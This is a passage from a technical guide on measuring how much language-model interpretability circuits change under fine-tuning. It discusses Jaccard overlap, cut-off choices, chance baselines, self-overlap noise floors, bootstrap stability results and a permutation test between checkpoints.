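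Types do not account for all the overlap, because some heads also recur from task to task. When Hanna and colleagues removed the backbone from their comparison, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median Jaccard index only fell from 0.11 to 0.10. They must have removed more than the edges common to every circuit, because if those edges made up half of each circuit, any two circuits would have had an index of at least one third to begin with. Perhaps they removed every edge attached to an MLP block, in which case the remaining overlap is in edges between heads.

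A stricter baseline shuffles the connections of each circuit while keeping the number of edges that every node sends and receives. Overlap above this baseline reflects only whether the two circuits connect the same pairs of nodes. Because the shuffle keeps each circuit's nodes fixed, it can't provide evidence that the nodes themselves survived fine-tuning. To test that, a researcher can also extract the tuned model's circuits for several unrelated tasks and compare each with the base circuit. If the base circuit for naming the indirect object overlaps at 0.4 with the tuned circuit for the same task, and at around 0.1 with the tuned circuits for other tasks, most of the overlap is specific to the task. This comparison requires one more extraction per task, but no assumption about what a random circuit would look like.

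## How the cut-off moves the overlap

A scoring method gives every edge a number, and a cut-off then determines which edges form the circuit. Moving the cut-off can change the Jaccard index a great deal even when the scores stay the same. In the six-edge example, edge 5 ranks fifth in the base checkpoint and third in the tuned one, while edges 3 and 4 move down. Keeping the top $k$ edges in both checkpoints gives these results:

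| $k$ | Base circuit | Tuned circuit | Jaccard index | Jaccard index at chance overlap | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 5} | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 5} | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 5} and either 4 or 6 | 1.00 or 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.00 or −0.20 |

With two edges, fine-tuning seems to have changed nothing, and with three it seems to have replaced a third of the circuit. The index rises from three edges to four, but the excess over chance falls, because any two sets of four edges out of six overlap a lot. At five edges, edges 4 and 6 tie at 0.04 in the tuned checkpoint, and the index is 1.00 or 0.67 depending on which one the software lists first. Ties also occur in real extractions. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026),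 which compares the ten highest-scoring heads of different checkpoints, reports the overlap both for a fixed tie-breaking rule and for random choice among tied heads.

Researchers set the cut-off in four main ways. They keep a fixed number or percentage of edges, keep every edge that scores above a fixed threshold, look for the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness target, or train a mask with a penalty on its size. Each method can exaggerate or hide the effect of fine-tuning.

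### A fixed number or percentage of edges

Owusu and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges in each checkpoint. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, where they fine-tuned models on five kinds of mathematical problem and extracted a circuit at successive stages. Hanna and colleagues needed only 1–2% of the edges to reach 85% faithfulness in 2024, but Wang, Hu and colleagues used harder tasks and a larger model. Keeping a fixed percentage of edges depends only on their ranks, so scaling all the scores up or down doesn't change the circuit. It also makes both circuits the same size, so a size difference can't limit the Jaccard index.

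A cut-off set as a percentage of edges may keep far more or fewer edges than the model uses. Suppose GPT-2 small uses the same 400 edges for a task before and after fine-tuning. A 5% circuit has 1,625 edges, so 1,225 of them have scores near zero. If the ranking of those low-scoring edges is noise, the two circuits share the 400 real edges and about 47 others by chance. The Jaccard index is then 0.16, even though the mechanism has not changed.

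Now suppose that fine-tuning quadruples the mechanism, so that the tuned model uses the old 400 edges and 1,200 new ones. The tuned circuit has only 25 filler edges, but the base circuit still has 1,225, and the expected index is again 0.16, the same as if fine-tuning had changed nothing. In practice the filler edges would probably agree somewhat better, since the tuned model starts from the base model's weights. But both circuits would have 1,625 edges whether or not the mechanism grew, so comparing their sizes would not reveal the growth.

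When a circuit's size is fixed, a new edge can enter only if an old one leaves. An experiment by Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, shows how large this effect can be, although they changed the prompts and not the weights. They extracted a 5% circuit for addition from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and another of the same size from an equal mixture of addition prompts and prompts asking which object is in a given box. Only 43% of the edges in the mixture's circuit were also in the addition circuit, so 57% of the addition circuit's edges had dropped out, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.27. Yet both circuits were equally faithful on addition (0.92). Similarly, if fine-tuning gave a model a second mechanism for its task, a fixed percentage could push out many of the first mechanism's edges, even if the first mechanism still worked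 as before.

Circuits of the same size may also differ in how complete they are. For addition and subtraction, the 5% circuit that Wang, Hu and colleagues extracted was 77.5% faithful before fine-tuning and more than 80% faithful at later stages.

Their data also show how much the overlap depends on $k$. Within one model, they counted how many of the top $k$ edges for addition and subtraction also appear in the top $k$ for two other tasks. The Jaccard indices here are calculated from those counts.

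| $k$ | Shared with multiplication and division | Jaccard index | Shared with number sequences | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 0.34 | 42 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 187 | 0.23 | 156 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 357 | 0.22 | 286 | 0.17 |

The two arithmetic circuits share half their edges at a cut-off of $k = 100$ and about a third at $k = 1{,}000$. Nearly all of this drop happens before $k = 500$. Going from 100 to 500 adds 400 edges to each list and 136 shared edges, or 34%. Going from 500 to 1,000 adds 500 edges to each list and 170 shared edges, which is again 34%. The overlap is therefore greatest among the strongest 100 edges, which may include many of the connections between MLP blocks that Hanna and colleagues found in the circuits of every task.

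Chance contributes almost nothing to these overlaps. Pythia-1.4B, the paper's main model, has about 231,000 edges if they are counted the same way as for GPT-2 small, so two random lists of 1,000 edges would share about four. By the same count, a 5% circuit has more than 11,000 edges. The lists in the table cover less than a tenth of that, so the overlap at 1,000 edges may be a poor guide to the overlap of the full circuits.

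### A fixed absolute score

A researcher can instead keep every edge that scores at least a fixed value, such as 0.10. The base circuit in the example is then {1, 2, 3, 4}. Suppose fine-tuning doubles all six base scores and changes nothing else. Edge 5 now scores 0.10 and enters the circuit, so the Jaccard index is 4/5, or 0.8, even though every edge has the same rank and the same share of the total as before.

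Fine-tuning can scale up all EAP-IG scores by roughly the same factor if it sharpens the model's output, meaning that the model gives its preferred answer a larger lead over the others. In the simplest case, the tuned model computes the same thing as the base model up to the last step, then multiplies all its logits by two. It ranks the answers in the same order, but its logit differences are twice as large. If the metric is the logit difference, this doubles the gradient in every EAP-IG score, and therefore the score itself.

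With other metrics, sharpening can make the scores smaller. For example, if a prompt has two plausible answers and the logit of the right one is higher by 1, the model gives the right answer a probability of 73%. Tripling the logits raises this to 95%, which is so close to the maximum that the probability responds less to small changes in the activations. If the metric is the probability of the right answer, the EAP score of each edge on this prompt falls by about 31%. A fixed threshold would then make the circuit look smaller after fine-tuning, again even though the same edges matter.

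An absolute threshold can also hide real change. With a threshold of 0.10, the tuned circuit in the six-edge example is {1, 2, 5}, and its Jaccard index with the base circuit is 0.4. If fine-tuning had also doubled all the tuned scores, edge 3 would score 0.18 and stay in the circuit. The index would rise to 0.6, even though edge 3's share of the total would still have fallen from 0.12 to 0.09.

ACDC's fixed threshold has a similar problem, but the effect of sharpening is harder to predict than with EAP-IG because the shift in predictions that the threshold limits does not grow in exact proportion to the logits.

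Dividing each checkpoint's scores by their sum before applying the threshold removes the effect of scale. Another option is to keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for a chosen share of the total score. Rai and colleagues use a 99% share to group prompts that may rely on similar mechanisms. A share that high would be less suitable for choosing the circuits themselves, because a long tail of tiny scores could add thousands of edges.

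### The smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness target

According to Rai and colleagues, the usual rule for a single model is to take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a certain faithfulness, generally 80% or more. This rule is useful for comparing checkpoints because it lets the circuit grow and shrink. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented concepts and then trained them on other material, using a faithfulness target of 70%. Circuit density, the number of edges divided by the largest possible number, rose as the models learned the concepts. During the later training it rose briefly, then fell as the models forgot them. If the researchers had fixed the number of edges, density could have changed only through the number of nodes those edges touch.

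Cutting off both circuits at the same target can leave them with unequal sizes, which limits the Jaccard index, and the limit depends on the target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a normally trained model with one trained adversarially, on inputs altered to cause mistakes. On IOI, the normally trained model has the smaller circuit at a target of 70%, and the two circuits are the same size at 80–85%. At 90%, the normally trained model needs 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needs 1,000. At 95%, they need 16,000 and 2,000. The Jaccard index therefore cannot exceed 0.25 at 90% or 0.125 at 95%.

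The circuit sizes diverge because the normally trained model's faithfulness levels off after 85–90%, so each further point requires many more edges. Choosing a circuit by where a nearly flat curve crosses a cut-off will magnify small differences between checkpoints.

A high target can also hide change by making both circuits dense. In a graph the size of GPT-2 small's, a circuit of 16,000 edges includes almost half of all edges, so it would contain about half of any other circuit's edges by chance.

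A low target hides change in another way. Suppose, as a simplification, that a circuit's faithfulness equals the sum of its edges' normalised scores. In the six-edge example, edges 1 and 2 then reach 70% in both checkpoints, so the Jaccard index is 1 at that target, because all the changes are in the remaining 30%. A target of 80% requires three edges and gives 0.5, and a target of 90% requires four and gives 0.6.

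Published studies disagree about which targets are reasonable. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* treats subgraphs below 85% as too incomplete to count as circuits, while Yao and colleagues find that targets of 90% or higher often give circuits too large to interpret. When they repeated part of their analysis at 80% instead of 70%, the correlation between a circuit's density and how well the model learned the concept went from 0.45 to 0.47. The correlation for a measure of how far the circuit depends on a few hub nodes fell from 0.44 to 0.32. They conclude that their findings are robust to the target, which seems fair for density but less so for hubs. Their check concerns the shape of circuits, so it doesn't show how the overlap between two checkpoints would change with the target.

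The list of circuit sizes that the researcher tries can matter as much as the faithfulness target. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual gender in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, increases circuit size in steps of 10,000 edges to find a circuit with 80% faithfulness. If a base checkpoint needed 10,500 edges and a tuned one 9,500, this search would return circuits of 20,000 and 10,000 edges, and their Jaccard index could not exceed 0.5. If they needed 10,500 and 19,500, it would return 20,000 for both and hide the growth in circuit size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a finer grid, with small circuits of 30 to 300 edges followed by 20 larger sizes, each a constant multiple of the one before.

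Whether a circuit meets the cut-off also depends on how researchers average faithfulness over prompts. The animacy study calculates faithfulness for each pair of prompts and averages the results, but researchers can also apply the formula given earlier to the average logit differences. Suppose that corrupting the prompt lowers the logit difference by 4 in one pair and by 0.5 in another, and that the circuit recovers 3 and 0.5 of these drops. The average of the two ratios is 87.5%, but the ratio of the totals is 78%, so the circuit would meet an 85% target only by the first method. A comparison of two checkpoints should use the same method for both.

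### A learned mask with a sparsity penalty

Learned-mask methods have no list of scores to cut. They choose the circuit by minimising a loss such as

$$D(\text{model}, \text{circuit}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of edges kept})$$

where $D$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each edge. An edge stays in the circuit if removing it would raise $D$ by more than $\lambda$. The penalty therefore works like an absolute threshold, with the same dependence on scale. If fine-tuning makes $D$ twice as large for every possible circuit, keeping the same $\lambda$ has the same effect as halving it, and the tuned circuit gains edges.

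If the base model can barely do the task, its predictions hardly depend on the information that the corrupted prompt removes. Even an empty circuit then has a small $D$, so the mask drops nearly every edge. Fine-tuning seems to have created the circuit from nothing, although part of it may already have been present in the base model but too weak to survive the penalty. Adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ until both circuits have the same number of edges solves this, but brings back the problems of using a fixed circuit size.

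When a model has two routes to the same answer, identical mechanisms can look different under any method, but the problem is especially serious for learned masks. The penalty favours keeping only one route, and small differences between training runs can determine which. Learned masks can also miss a real loss. If the base model's mask kept one route and fine-tuning destroys the other, the two circuits will match perfectly. Starting the tuned checkpoint's mask from the base circuit would make the choice of route more consistent, but it would also bias the search toward finding no change. Owusu and colleagues, Wang, Hu and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues all used EAP-IG to compare checkpoints, so their results don't show how large these effects are in practice.

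### Plotting overlap against circuit size

Because no single cut-off is free of bias, it is better to show the overlap at many circuit sizes. The researcher ranks the edges in each checkpoint, computes the Jaccard index of the top $k$ for values of $k$ from a few edges to most of the graph, and plots the results as a curve. A second curve shows the index expected by chance, which is $k/(2N-k)$ for a graph of $N$ edges. Both curves reach 1 at $k = N$, so a rise in the overlap curve near the right-hand end is informative only if it exceeds the rise in the chance curve.

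For GPT-2 small, the overlap expected by chance rises from 0.003 for circuits of 200 edges to 0.76 for circuits of 28,000. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* reports a similarly high random baseline of 0.75–0.77 in one test of whether extraction from a single checkpoint is repeatable. That baseline implies that the selected sets covered about 86% of the available items.

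Some edges are much more likely than others to enter any circuit, so a stricter chance curve is also useful. The same study compares a dense model with a 75%-sparse one, both trained by reinforcement learning, and finds Jaccard indices of 0.163 and 0.142 for the top ten groups of connections on two sets of prompts. A baseline that samples groups according to their scores gives 0.155 and 0.137, so the overlap is about what we would expect from two lists that favour high-scoring groups.

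When circuits are small, the overlap expected by chance is so low that almost any overlap exceeds it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) extracts circuits under 7,561 combinations of reasonable analysis choices. The average Jaccard index between them is 0.14, about 45 times the chance level for circuits of 200 edges, yet the median pair shares only 4% of its edges. In very small circuits, a single edge can also change the index sharply. Méloux and colleagues extracted IOI circuits of 3 to 12 edges from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with different settings. One 3-edge circuit shared 2 edges with a 6-edge circuit, for an index of 0.29, and sharing the third edge would have raised it to 0.5.

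The plot should also mark the circuit size at which each checkpoint reaches the chosen faithfulness target. To the left of both marks, the curve shows the overlap between partial circuits, since both are too small to reach the target. If the marks are far apart, fine-tuning has probably changed how many edges the task needs, which a single overlap figure at a fixed size would not show.

When two circuits differ in size, containment is easier to interpret than the Jaccard index. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which compares circuits of 400 to 3,600 edges from different samples of prompts, reports containment in both directions alongside the Jaccard index. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges, and compares the resulting circuits across random seeds. On IOI, the median Jaccard index is only 0.53, but 93% of the smaller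 circuit lies inside the larger. These figures would be expected if the larger circuit had about 1.7 times as many edges and contained nearly all of the smaller one.

Researchers can also plot containment as a curve. They fix the base circuit at the size that meets the target and measure how much of it appears in the tuned checkpoint's top $k$ edges as $k$ grows. In the six-edge example, the tuned checkpoint's top three edges contain two thirds of the base circuit {1, 2, 3}, and its top four contain all of it. Edge 3 has only moved from third place to fourth, but it would be counted as lost if only the top three edges were compared.

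## How much two circuits from the same model differ

The overlap curves described so far compare one extraction from each checkpoint. A second extraction from the same checkpoint, with different prompts for the same task, usually gives a slightly different circuit and sometimes a very different one. The overlap between two such circuits is the self-overlap. Suppose two extractions from the base model share 70% of their edges, and an extraction from the tuned model also shares 70% of its edges with each of them. These results don't suggest that fine-tuning changed the circuit, but without the self-overlap, a reader might conclude that it replaced 30% of the edges.

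### Why one model gives different circuits

An edge matters more on some prompts than on others. Méloux and colleagues used exact patching to measure each edge's effect on each prompt in GPT-2 small, for IOI and for Greater-Than, a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year. An edge's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts divided by the mean effect, was often about 0.5. For EAP's estimates of the same effects it often exceeded 1, so the approximation adds noise of its own.

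Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. With $n$ prompts, the typical relative error of the average is the coefficient of variation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For a coefficient of 1, that is 10% with 100 prompts and 5% with 400. This is enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one, but not to rank two edges with nearly equal scores. For example, if two edges have true average effects of 0.0105 and 0.0100, a coefficient of 1 and independent errors, the weaker edge gets the higher score about a quarter of the time with 400 prompts. If the cut-off then falls between them, the circuit includes the weaker edge and omits the stronger one.

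In a graph with tens of thousands of edges, a 5% cut-off probably falls among many edges with similar scores. Edges near the cut-off therefore enter and leave the circuit from one sample of prompts to the next, while the strongest edges stay. Using four times as many prompts only halves the sampling error in the scores.

### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much the finished circuits vary. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. For each combination of model and task, they created 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset. They ran the whole EAP-IG extraction on every dataset and computed the Jaccard index for pairs of the resulting circuits. They then did the same with freshly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts.

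| What varied | Mean Jaccard index | Share of edges in common | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 72% | 0.44 |
| fresh datasets | 0.790 | 88% | 0.30 |
| paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 0.15 |

The circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. The third column uses the earlier relation to convert the Jaccard index $J$ to the share of edges in common, $2J/(1+J)$. For 0.561 this gives 72%. If the two circuits differ in size, the formula gives the number of shared edges divided by the average size. Converting an average index slightly overstates the average share, because the formula flattens out as $J$ rises, so 72% is an upper estimate.

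The averages hide large differences between models and tasks:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
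| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The agreement prompts were too simple to paraphrase, so the paraphrase average covers only five of the eight rows. On those five rows, the bootstrap average is 0.43 and the fresh-data average is 0.75. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement is also not very informative, because the extracted circuit has only one edge. Overlap is least predictable for the IOI circuits of Llama-3.2-1B. The Jaccard index between pairs of bootstrap circuits has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs must be nearly identical and others nearly disjoint.

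Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only the one-edge circuit meets this criterion.

They also found that instruction tuning did not significantly change how stable the circuits were. The bootstrap figures support this, averaging 0.49 over the three tasks for the base Llama model and 0.45 for the tuned one. The fresh-data figures support it less well (0.80 and 0.68), and on Greater-Than the two models are far apart, at 0.74 and 0.51. A researcher comparing these two checkpoints should therefore measure the self-overlap of both. Similar stability also doesn't show that the two models have the same circuits, because each model's circuits can vary by the same amount around quite different averages.

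### Why bootstrap and fresh data disagree

The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is surprising, because two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. If an edge's effect has variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts, its average over $n$ fresh prompts has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Its average over a bootstrap dataset of $n$ prompts varies by almost exactly the same amount around the original dataset's average, even though only about 63% of the original prompts appear in it. Méloux and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more stable when the prompts change, but fresh datasets have sampling noise too.

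For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error is 0.66 for the bootstrap circuits and 0.15 for the circuits from fresh datasets. Bootstrapping repeats some prompts and drops others, which could hardly make a circuit fail on four times as many prompts, so the two experiments must differ in some other way. The fresh datasets may have been larger, their prompts may have been more uniform, or the extraction may have returned larger circuits from them. Méloux and colleagues do not distinguish between these possibilities.

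A self-overlap taken from the literature is a poor noise floor for a new comparison. A Jaccard index of 0.60 between checkpoints would look like a clear sign of change against a floor of 0.79, but like no change against a floor of 0.56. The floor has to be measured on the same checkpoints, with the same number of prompts, prompt generator and cut-off as the comparison.

### Changing the settings

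Researchers also choose how to score edges, how to combine the scores and what to substitute for an ablated activation. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and got circuits of 3 to 33 edges. For each task, they then compared each circuit with the median circuit, the most central of the seven.

On subject–verb agreement, the other six circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.53 and 0.96 with the median circuit. On Greater-Than, the lowest index was 0.086, for a circuit of 10 edges that shared three with the 28-edge median circuit. On IOI, the lowest was 0.071, for circuits of 9 and 6 edges that shared one. Most of the IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so here the settings were producing different fragments of a mechanism rather than different complete circuits.

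Some low Jaccard values come only from a difference in circuit size. In the base Llama model, one setting returned a circuit of 448 edges for IOI, while the median circuit had 7. Their Jaccard index was 0.016, the highest value those sizes allow, so the larger circuit contained all 7 edges.

The study also extracted 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, varying the data and several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The edge from the layer 10 MLP to the logits appeared in 92% of them, and the edge from the layer 9 MLP to the layer 10 MLP appeared in 89%.

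Comparisons between checkpoints normally use the same settings for both, so differences in settings don't add variation. But the result then holds only for those settings and for the corrupted prompts used. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small, the circuits changed with the strength of the noise.

### Different prompts for the same task

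A researcher may also compare circuits from groups of prompts that differ systematically while the task stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports overlap both within and between such groups. The task was to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a repeated sequence. The researchers built the prompts from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a control set that mixed the bands. For five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition, each from newly generated prompts.

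| Model | Same band | Different bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

Suppose a researcher extracted one circuit for rare tokens and one for common tokens from Pythia-1.4B and found a Jaccard index of 0.366. By the conversion above, the two circuits share about 54% of their edges. Two circuits for the same frequency band share only about 56%, so nearly all of the difference would appear between any two circuits extracted from this model. The 54% overlap is therefore not strong evidence that the model handles rare tokens differently.

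The confidence intervals for all five gaps exclude zero, so the token band affects which edges ACDC selects. But the gaps are small, at 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation of the Jaccard index across repeated draws. Only 1–2% of the edges that seemed specific to one band appeared in all three extractions for that band. Even so, circuits extracted from one set of prompts achieved 99–102% of their original accuracy on another set from the same band. Low self-overlap may therefore mean that the model has several interchangeable routes and each extraction picks a different one.

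Such a small gap might also mean that the procedure can't detect real differences. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. In those models, the same procedure found differences in both the structure of the circuits and what they did.

Wording matters more than token frequency. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as an IOI sentence with three people instead of two, and extracted a 5% circuit for each variant a model could handle. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read a list of eight objects in boxes and named the object in one of them. The instructions were identical each time, and only the position of the answer changed. Circuits for neighbouring positions had Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76, but the circuits for the first and last positions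 had an index of 0.41, or about 58% of their edges in common.

Across 136 pairs of variants, the median overlap index was 0.54 when each circuit also worked on the other variant, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. An overlap of about 0.55 is therefore weak evidence of whether two circuits are interchangeable. It is also risky to word the prompts differently for the two checkpoints, for example by using a chat format for the tuned model and plain text for the base model, because the wording alone could lower the overlap by as much as fine-tuning does.

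Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace much of the effect of wording to sentence templates. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A circuit from a mixed dataset is therefore partly an average of two circuits, and its edges depend on how many prompts of each kind the dataset contains. If the proportions vary from sample to sample, self-overlap falls even when the number of prompts stays the same. Keeping the proportions fixed, or extracting a circuit for each template, removes this source of noise.

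### A scoring method meant to reduce the noise

Wu and colleagues also propose a new way to score edges, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $m$ steps. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in the activation, whereas CEAP multiplies each slope by the change during that step:

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

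Here $a_k$ is one number in the edge's activation at step $k$, and $g_k$ is the slope of the metric with respect to that number. The edge's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its activation.

CEAP and EAP-IG give different scores when the activation moves unevenly. Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and the slope is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The metric changes by 2 × 0.9, or 1.8, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2, or 1, because it weights the two slopes equally, as if half of the movement took place where the slope was zero. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the same order as their exact patching effects, which EAP-IG does not always do.

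The stability test used four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a set of about 10,000, and compared the resulting circuits in all six pairs. It covered four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues, with circuits extracted separately for each template. CEAP's average overlap was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same, at similar faithfulness.

The evidence for greater stability comes from these experiments rather than the proof, because a method can rank edges correctly on average and still vary between samples, or give the same wrong ranking every time. With only six overlapping pairs for each setting, small advantages are uncertain. CEAP may make circuits from the same model more similar, but researchers who use it still have to measure the noise floor.

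### A test for two checkpoints

The comparison between token bands can serve as a model for a comparison between checkpoints, with the base and tuned models in place of two bands. The researcher generates several separate samples of prompts for the task, all of the same size and with the same mix of templates. For each sample, they extract one circuit from the base checkpoint and one from the tuned checkpoint, with the same settings. They then compute the average overlap among the base circuits, among the tuned circuits, and between base and tuned circuits. The gap is

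$$\text{gap} = \frac{W_B + W_T}{2} - A$$

where $W_B$ and $W_T$ are the average overlaps within the base and within the tuned checkpoint, and $A$ is the average overlap between them.

$A$ should include only pairs from different samples of prompts. Circuits found in two checkpoints with the same prompts share sampling noise, which raises their overlap. For example, a checkpoint compared with an exact copy of itself on the same prompts has an overlap of 1, even if its self-overlap across samples is only 0.6. So when a study extracts one circuit per checkpoint from a single shared set of prompts, an overlap well below the floor suggests a change larger than the effect of switching prompts, but an overlap at or slightly above the floor doesn't rule out a change.

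Suppose a researcher draws eight samples and extracts 5% circuits of 1,625 edges from a model the size of GPT-2 small. These numbers are invented:

| Comparison | Pairs of circuits | Average Jaccard index | Edges shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| base with base | 28 | 0.62 | 1,244 |
| tuned with tuned | 28 | 0.58 | 1,193 |
| base with tuned, different samples | 56 | 0.45 | 1,009 |

Edge overlap is 0.60 between two circuits from the same checkpoint and 0.45 between a base circuit and a tuned circuit, a gap of 0.15. On average, a base circuit and a tuned circuit each lack 616 of the other's 1,625 edges, or 38%. Two circuits from the same checkpoint lack about 406 of each other's edges. Subtracting this noise floor leaves about 210 edges, or 13% of the circuit, as the difference associated with the checkpoint.

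A permutation test shows whether a gap this large could arise by chance. If fine-tuning had no effect on the circuit, it would not matter which of the two circuits from each sample carries the label "base". The researcher therefore swaps the labels in some of the samples, recomputes the gap, and repeats this for every possible choice of samples. There are $2^8 = 256$ choices. Swapping a given set of samples has the same effect as swapping all the others, so this leaves 128 different labellings. If every pair of circuits had exactly the average overlap of its row above, the results would be:

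| Samples swapped | Number of labellings | Average overlap within groups | Average overlap between groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| 1 or 7 | 8 | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.075 |
| 2 or 6 | 28 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.021 |
| 3 or 5 | 56 | 0.520 | 0.530 | −0.011 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.514 | 0.536 | −0.021 |

The true labelling has the largest gap of the 128, so the probability of a gap this large by chance is 1/128, or about 0.008. In real data the overlaps would scatter around their averages, and some of the swapped labellings would have gaps closer to the true one. The number of samples limits what the test can detect. With four samples there are only eight labellings, so the smallest possible probability is 0.125. With six samples it is 0.031.

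Bootstrapping all the samples from one dataset can produce false positives. Every bootstrap sample is drawn from the same original prompts, so if the two checkpoints happen to respond a little differently to those particular prompts, the difference appears in every resample, and taking more resamples only makes it look more certain. Samples that share no prompts avoid this problem, and they are easy to generate for template tasks such as IOI.

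The size of the gap, in edges or as a share of the circuit, matters more than the p-value. With enough samples the test will detect even a tiny gap, as the comparison of token bands did with gaps of 0.013. The researcher should also report the two within-checkpoint averages separately, because fine-tuning can make extraction noisier or more stable without replacing any part of the mechanism. Running the test again with weighted overlap would show whether the gap lies in the strong edges or near the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues note that their measure counts all edges equally and could miss a stable core. Subtracting self-overlap also accounts for chance overlap if the circuits are the same size, since chance raises the overlaps within and between checkpoints equally. In their study of fine-tuning, Wang, Hu and colleagues ran a related check that perturbs the input prompts.

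Faithfulness also needs a noise floor when a researcher runs one checkpoint's circuit inside another. Rai and colleagues estimated one for each variant by resampling its 200 test prompts twice, measuring the same circuit's faithfulness on both resamples, and repeating this 2,000 times. They set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and floors ranged from 1.3 for one arithmetic variant to 21.9 for one variant of the box task. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if its shortfall was larger than the floor.

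### What the test cannot detect

The test generalises over prompts but not over training runs. The researcher has only one base checkpoint and one tuned checkpoint, and a second fine-tuning run on the same data, with the examples in a different random order, could produce a different circuit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tuned circuits from separate runs overlap at 0.47 with each other and at 0.45 with the base circuit. Each run has then changed the circuit, but mostly in a different way, so little of the change is a consistent effect of the training data. To check this, the researcher needs several tuned checkpoints and the average overlap between their circuits, in addition to the overlaps within and between the original two checkpoints.

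Errors that the scoring method makes in every extraction are harder to detect than sampling noise. Sampling noise makes two circuits look more different than they are, and the noise floor corrects for this, but a consistent error usually makes them look more similar. For example, EAP misses edges into a head whose attention is saturated, whichever prompts the researcher uses. If fine-tuning changes where that head gets its information, both the old edge and the new one can be missing from every circuit. Self-overlap and the overlap between checkpoints then both stay high, and the change goes unseen. Edges in the MLP backbone could also hide changes if the method scores them highly regardless of what they contribute to the task.

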